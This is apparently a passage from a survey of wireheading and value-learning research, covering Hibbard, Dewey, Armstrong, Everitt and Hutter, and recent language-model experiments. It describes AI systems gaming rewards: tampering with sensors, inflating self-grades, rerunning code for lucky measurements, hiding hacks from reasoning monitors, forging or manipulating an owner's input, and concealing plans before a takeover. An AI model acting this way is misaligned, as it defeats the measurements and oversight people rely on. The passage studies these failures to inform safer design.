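In Hibbard's simplest example, the agent directly observes a variable that takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent gets utility 1 for each step on which it predicts the variable correctly. It can overwrite its observation of the variable, but not the variable itself. If it keeps watching, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. If it overwrites its observation, its average falls to 0.5, so it keeps watching. An agent that got utility for predicting its observations would overwrite them, since it could then predict them correctly and get utility 1 on every step.

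In his other example, the agent must infer a variable it can never see from two that it can. The three variables cycle through a fixed pattern, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. An agent that faked its observations would miss the disruptions and guess the hidden variable less accurately, so again the agent doesn't tamper with its observations.

The main drawback is that the designers must write the utility function before the model exists. They can only supply specifications, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent must match to something in its learned model. It may find no match, or several. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to make this work, but accepts that the method is impossible in a completely unknown environment. He also knows of no algorithm that finds the best model, so a real agent would need an approximation. In his 2013 note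 on wireheading, he accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

Hibbard presents two examples and no general proof, and both examples are unusually favorable. The agent gets utility for guessing the state of a world it cannot influence, so only accurate information is useful to it. He concedes that in a deterministic world, an agent with a perfect model would have no reason to keep observing it. But the idea probably applies beyond his examples. An agent that wants a full warehouse, and whose model includes the delusion box, can work out that faking a picture of a full warehouse leaves the real one empty. It therefore gains nothing from the box, even if it has no further use for accurate observations. The remaining difficulty is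 specifying the warehouse in the utility function, which is also the problem that value learning addresses.

### Experiments

Aslanides included an early demonstration of wireheading in AIXIjs. One tile in a maze let the agent change its sensors so that every later reward read as the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The ordinary dispenser gave a reward of 100. The agent searched normally for the dispenser until the special tile came within its planning range of six steps, then went straight to the tile. Afterward it stopped doing anything useful. The agent did alter the measurement, but Aslanides built the demonstration to illustrate the theory, and the result was almost inevitable.

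In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) looked for the same behavior in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They distinguish wireheading from ordinary reward hacking, in which the measurement works as built but poorly reflects what the designers wanted, as with the robot that drives in circles.

They trained the models for 500 rounds on single-digit arithmetic, on judging whether film reviews were positive, and on one-sentence news summaries. There were three conditions:

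- Control: the model answered, and its reward was an external score.
- Honest: the model answered and graded itself, but its reward was still the external score.
- Selfgrade: the model answered and graded itself, and its own grade was its reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, it reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades but got about 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can learn its task while cheating.

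The important comparison is with the Honest condition, where the models used the same self-grading prompt but gained nothing from a high grade. Inflation on summaries was still about 0.55, so the link to reward can explain only the remaining 0.37 or so. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence. Some of it may come from their accuracy measure, ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Good summaries often score low on ROUGE, so a fair self-grade could look inflated.

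By their definition, the Selfgrade result shows a model altering the measurement. But the experimenters gave the model control over the measurement and rewarded it for increasing the measured value, so they did not test whether it would find what Ring and Orseau call the delusion box. The experiment shows that ordinary training will lead models to exploit such a channel, even models far weaker than today's best, but it does not show that a model would look for one.

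Reports on stronger models in 2026 mostly describe the other failure, in which a model exploits a flawed score. *Reward Hacking*, an online guide to Anthropic's model card for its Mythos Preview model, describes the model rerunning identical code to try for a better reading. The model's notes included the phrase "same code, lucky measurement". It exploited noise in the measurements without tampering with the instrument that produced them.

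Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% rarer. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

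The hacks themselves exploited flawed scores, but training also corrupted a measurement that people rely on. Anyone who judged the run by how often the model mentioned hacking would have seen a large improvement while the hacking was getting worse. These figures don't show that the model meant to hide anything. The false reading went to the people overseeing the model, whereas a delusion box deceives the agent that programs it.

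## Dewey's proposal that agents learn what to value

Hibbard's agent needs a utility function that its designers write in advance, and nobody knows how to write one for a goal as complicated as human welfare. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed an agent that starts out uncertain about which utility function is right and uses its experience as evidence.

Dewey begins with an "agent implementation", his term for a physical structure that carries out a decision rule as long as nothing in the world interferes with it. The designers cannot count on the rest of the world, including whatever delivers the agent's rewards, to stay as they arranged it.

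Suppose a manager presses a reward button whenever a reinforcement-learning agent fills a shelf. The agent's only goal is reward, and filling shelves is a means to it. A weak agent fills shelves because it can find no other way to get the button pressed. A more intelligent agent can find more ways, such as pressing the button itself, so it is more likely to get reward without filling shelves. Dewey did not expect such an arrangement to last, because he had in mind I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly improve themselves.

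*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an agent planning to tamper with its reward would need to protect the result, as a reward-maximizer with a delusion box would, and so would have a reason to hide its plans until it could take over. Both arguments assume that the agent pursues reward. AIXI does so by definition, but not every system trained with rewards necessarily does.

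### Three decision rules

Dewey compares three agents that plan in the same way. Here h stands for a complete interaction history, from the agent's first action to the end of its lifespan. P₁(h | past, a) is the probability of that history, given what has happened so far and the action a that the agent is considering. Each agent takes the action with the highest value of:

Σₕ P₁(h | past, a) · score(h)

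The agents differ only in how they score a history:

| Agent | score(h) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | the sum of the rewards still to come in h |
| Observation-utility maximizer | U(h), for one fixed utility function U |
| Value learner | Σ_U P₂(U \| h) · U(h) |

P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given the history h. The value learner scores each possible history by averaging the utilities that a pool of candidate functions assign to it, weighting each function by its probability given that history.

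Dewey argues that an observation-utility maximizer will not rewrite its utility function U, because it evaluates any change using its current U, as Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agent does. He uses the same reasoning to argue that it will not fool its own sensors.

The claim about sensors is weaker. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is an observation-utility maximizer, and it uses the delusion box because its utility function depends only on its observations. Dewey's U can also depend on the agent's actions, so it could give a low score to any history in which the agent hung a picture of full shelves in front of its camera. But then the designers have to write a U that does this for every such trick.

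### Are these agents reward maximizers in disguise?

An early draft of the paper caused an argument online in April 2011. Curt Welch, writing in Tim Tyler's Usenet thread *Learning What to Value* (2011), objected that any real version of Dewey's agents would contain hardware that calculates expected value and hardware that picks actions to maximize the result. The first would in effect be a source of reward for the second. Since both are physical, he argued, a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover that it could tamper with the calculation.

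Dewey replied that his agent uses its present utility function to choose between futures, rather than trying to bring about a future in which its evaluator outputs a high number. He asked how changing that function would lead to a future that the present function scores highly. Hibbard raised a mathematical version of the objection. He defined a final reward equal to the agent's expected utility, set all earlier rewards to zero, and concluded that a reward maximizer would then behave identically to Dewey's agent. Dewey answered that rewards in this framework come from the environment as part of the observations, so nobody can simply define them to equal something else.

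Dewey seems to be right on this point. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the distinction using a box that issues rewards. An agent that wants high output from the box has a reason to hack it. If the agent instead uses the box as it is now to evaluate plans, the plan to hack the box gets a low score. The hardware can be the same in both cases. Africa and Ting instead favor protecting against wireheading with an architecture in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

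Another participant in the 2011 discussion thought fake utility was the more obvious problem, and asked how anyone could tell a system to maximize temperature instead of its perception of temperature. Dewey's replies did not settle this, and he acknowledged that his account of wireheading had been unconvincing and needed strengthening.

### What the agent gains by learning

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the value learner with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose the drone considers the two addresses equally likely. A correct delivery has a utility of 1 and a wrong one has a utility of 0. If the drone guesses, either delivery has an expected utility of 0.5, because its history contains no evidence about the address. Now suppose it can ask the customer, and asking reduces utility by 0.1. It expects to hear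 "home" or "work" with equal probability. After either answer, it will know which utility function is right and can satisfy it, so asking has an expected utility of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

The drone must score each future by what it will have learned by then. If it used its present, evenly divided beliefs, a delivery to either address would still be worth 0.5 after it had asked. Asking would then be worth only 0.4, so the drone would guess instead.

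*Value learners & wireheading* also points out that a value learner is an observation-utility maximizer with a fixed utility function. P₂ depends only on the history, so the designers could calculate the weighted average for every possible history in advance and use the result, U\*, as that function. The value learner's safety therefore depends on what counts as evidence under P₂.

### Can the agent choose what it learns?

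In a footnote, Dewey says that if the probabilities are well-behaved, the agent cannot purposefully make any utility function more probable. This follows if P₁ and P₂ agree, in the sense that both come from a single joint distribution over histories and utility functions. The average of P₂ over the histories that an action could lead to is then:

Σₕ P₁(h | past, a) · P₂(U | h) = P(U | past, a)

If the correct utility function is also independent of the agent's actions, the right-hand side is the same for every a. The drone can expect asking to move its belief in "home" from 1/2 to either 0 or 1, but the average of those outcomes is still 1/2.

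Both conditions matter. Suppose an agent thinks an easy goal and a hard goal are equally likely to be the right one. It can get a utility of 1 from the easy goal but only 0.2 from the hard one. If it finds out honestly which goal is right, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. It could instead forge a message from its owner saying that the easy goal is right. If P₂ counts the forged message as genuine evidence, the easy goal becomes certain and the agent gets 1.

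A P₂ that agreed with P₁ would prevent this. The agent's history includes the forgery, and the forged message would have been the same whatever the owner wanted, so it is no evidence of what the owner wants. The agent would still consider both goals equally likely, and the best it could do is pursue the easy one for an expected utility of 0.5, which makes honest learning the better choice.

The independence condition can fail even if the agent's beliefs are accurate. Suppose the right utility function is whatever the owner wants at the end. If the agent talks its owner into wanting the easy goal, that goal becomes the right one, and the agent again gets 1.

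One reader in 2011 complained that Dewey had left both probability functions undefined and could therefore hide the paper's problems in them. The reader conceded that a theory he preferred had a similar gap. The complaint is fair, because the agent gains from the forged message under one choice of P₂ but not under another, and Dewey does not explain how to build the safe one.

### Agents that influence their own values

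In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) examined this problem with an agent that considers baking cakes and killing people equally likely to be right. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which is right before acting.

If the agent judges its future actions by its present values, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The same mistake would make the drone guess. If the agent judges each future by the values it will have then, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

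But suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is now worth only 1, because the agent would then make one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay evenly divided until it hears the answer. It therefore avoids the question and kills three people. If cakes were the easier option, it would be eager to ask and might do harm to get the answer.

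Armstrong's remedy is "conservation of expected ethics", which requires that no action change the expected probability of any utility function. This turns the claim in Dewey's footnote into a design requirement. Armstrong then showed that it is not enough. Suppose the agent does not yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier, and expects to hear that the harder one is right. Its overall odds remain even, but hearing this would lower its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it still avoids asking. The requirement has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this stronger requirement, and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

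He therefore offered a cruder design that compensates the agent whenever it changes its values. When it switches from utility function u to v, its new utility is:

v − E(v | it switches) + E(u | the switch fails)

The added terms cancel any gain or loss the agent expects from the switch, so it has no reason to seek or prevent it. The drawback is that the agent will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

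Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, including Orseau, made these conditions exact in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's behavior cannot change the expected result. In one of their examples, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

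An unriggable process can still fail badly. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the goals, so that its goal will be for the other side to win. Each goal has a probability of 1/2 whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Dewey's footnote can therefore be true of an agent that still manipulates its learning process.

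Armstrong and colleagues' stricter condition is that the learning process be "uninfluenceable": the environment alone must determine the right reward function, and the agent's history can only reveal which environment it is in. They also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. According to *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, this is like asking what a truthful guard would have said if the agent had asked immediately, before it could interfere.

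A comment on that post points out that the condition protects the learning process but not the teacher. An agent that is certain from the start that it should maximize its teacher's smiles cannot influence what it learns, but it has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

### Learning values from reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, used reward as the evidence about the true utility function. A person with that function looks at the state of the world and gives a reward equal to the state's utility. The agent then rules out every candidate utility function that gives the state a different value.

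Without further constraints, this agent has exactly the same value function as a reinforcement learner. All the remaining utility functions give the state a utility equal to the reward, so their average is also the reward. The expected utility of every action is therefore its expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that believes with probability 2/3 that losing is worth −1 and with probability 1/3 that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to show 1. This evidence fits only the less likely utility function, so the agent concludes that losing was right and gets a value of 1.

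Everitt and Hutter's solution compares two predictions of the reward, one from the agent's model of the world, including its sensors, and one from its beliefs about utility functions. The agent may take only actions after which the two predictions agree. In the chess example, the first prediction after tampering is a certain reward of 1, but the second gives that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the agent may not tamper. Everitt and Hutter proved that the value of a permitted action depends only on the states it leads to and the agent's existing beliefs about utility. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

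They tested this in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The sensor could be accurate, show the reward with its sign reversed, or be stuck at −3 or 3. The reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3, the maximum reward. The constrained agent always chose from the permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate sensor.

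This result is useful because the designers do not have to list every form of tampering, though they still have to make the agent's two sets of beliefs consistent. In the experiment, they did this using two states in which they knew the sensor was accurate. Both the proof and the experiment cover only one action followed by one reward. The drone needs at least two steps, one to ask and one to deliver, and Everitt and Hutter left such cases open.

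### What became of value learning

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* took up Dewey's distinction early on by considering only systems whose utility functions value states of affairs.

Nick Bostrom brought value learning to a much wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an agent whose goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope, which it has not opened. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the book, calls Dewey's paper the main work on the subject in AI safety. The guide gives the example of an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might want to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as a clue to what it should value, and tricking the owner into saying it would only make the clue less reliable.

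A commenter on the guide objected that the owner's word also labels an action as a good example, so an AI could just as well learn that it should force the owner to say the word. The reply was that the word marks something as a training example but doesn't make it friendly. This is correct if the AI's model already separates the word from what it stands for, which again depends on P₂. Another commenter asked why anyone should expect the pool of utility functions to include an adequate one.

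Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considered a system that learns to rate outcomes from labeled examples. If people train it on examples of happy humans, it may learn to value anything human-shaped that says it is happy, and build cheap animatronic figures. More training would correct this, but the system might remove its own ability to learn because it currently rates a future with fewer figures as worse.

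Even a correctly learned goal may stop making sense when the system's model of the world changes. Soares imagines a system trained to produce diamond, which its trainers define by how carbon atoms bond. If the system later develops a model of physics based on protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any carbon atoms in that model. It needs some way to recognize that a nucleus with six protons is what its trainers meant by carbon.

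By 2019, Demski and Garrabrant considered the observation-utility maximizer a real advance. They wrote that a reward-maximizing agent may work against each attempt to stop it from wireheading, but that with Dewey's design "the problem vanishes". The designers still have to specify the goal, and an agent that learns it from people must be able to recognize people. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a drug that makes people want only the drug, which an agent that satisfies human preferences might hand out to make its job easier.

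Building an agent to assume that people's values cannot change does not solve this. *New year, new research agenda post* points out that an AI which models humans as impossible to manipulate will become extremely manipulative. If people give high ratings after it deceives them, it will conclude that they love being deceived. The independence condition in Dewey's footnote therefore has to hold in the world, not just in the agent's beliefs.

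Researchers still cite Dewey's paper, for example in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies the term "value learning" to reward hacking. LessWrong's entry on value learning credits Dewey with the idea. The entry describes it as unusual among alignment methods because it improves as AI becomes more capable, but says it starts to work only at around the level of artificial general intelligence.

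The main approach today is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that this usually fails to capture why people value things. A customer may want her sandwich delivered to work only because she expects to be there at lunchtime. A delivery drone that learns the preference without the reason will go to the wrong place when her plans change.

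*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) surveyed the field and found many systems that learn utility functions, but few that use them for anything beyond picking the action with the highest score. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) accepts the principle that an AI should choose its behavior under uncertainty about human values, which it associates mainly with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It criticizes work in this tradition for concentrating on how a system might learn to behave well and giving much less attention to how people could check whether a system in use behaves well as conditions change.
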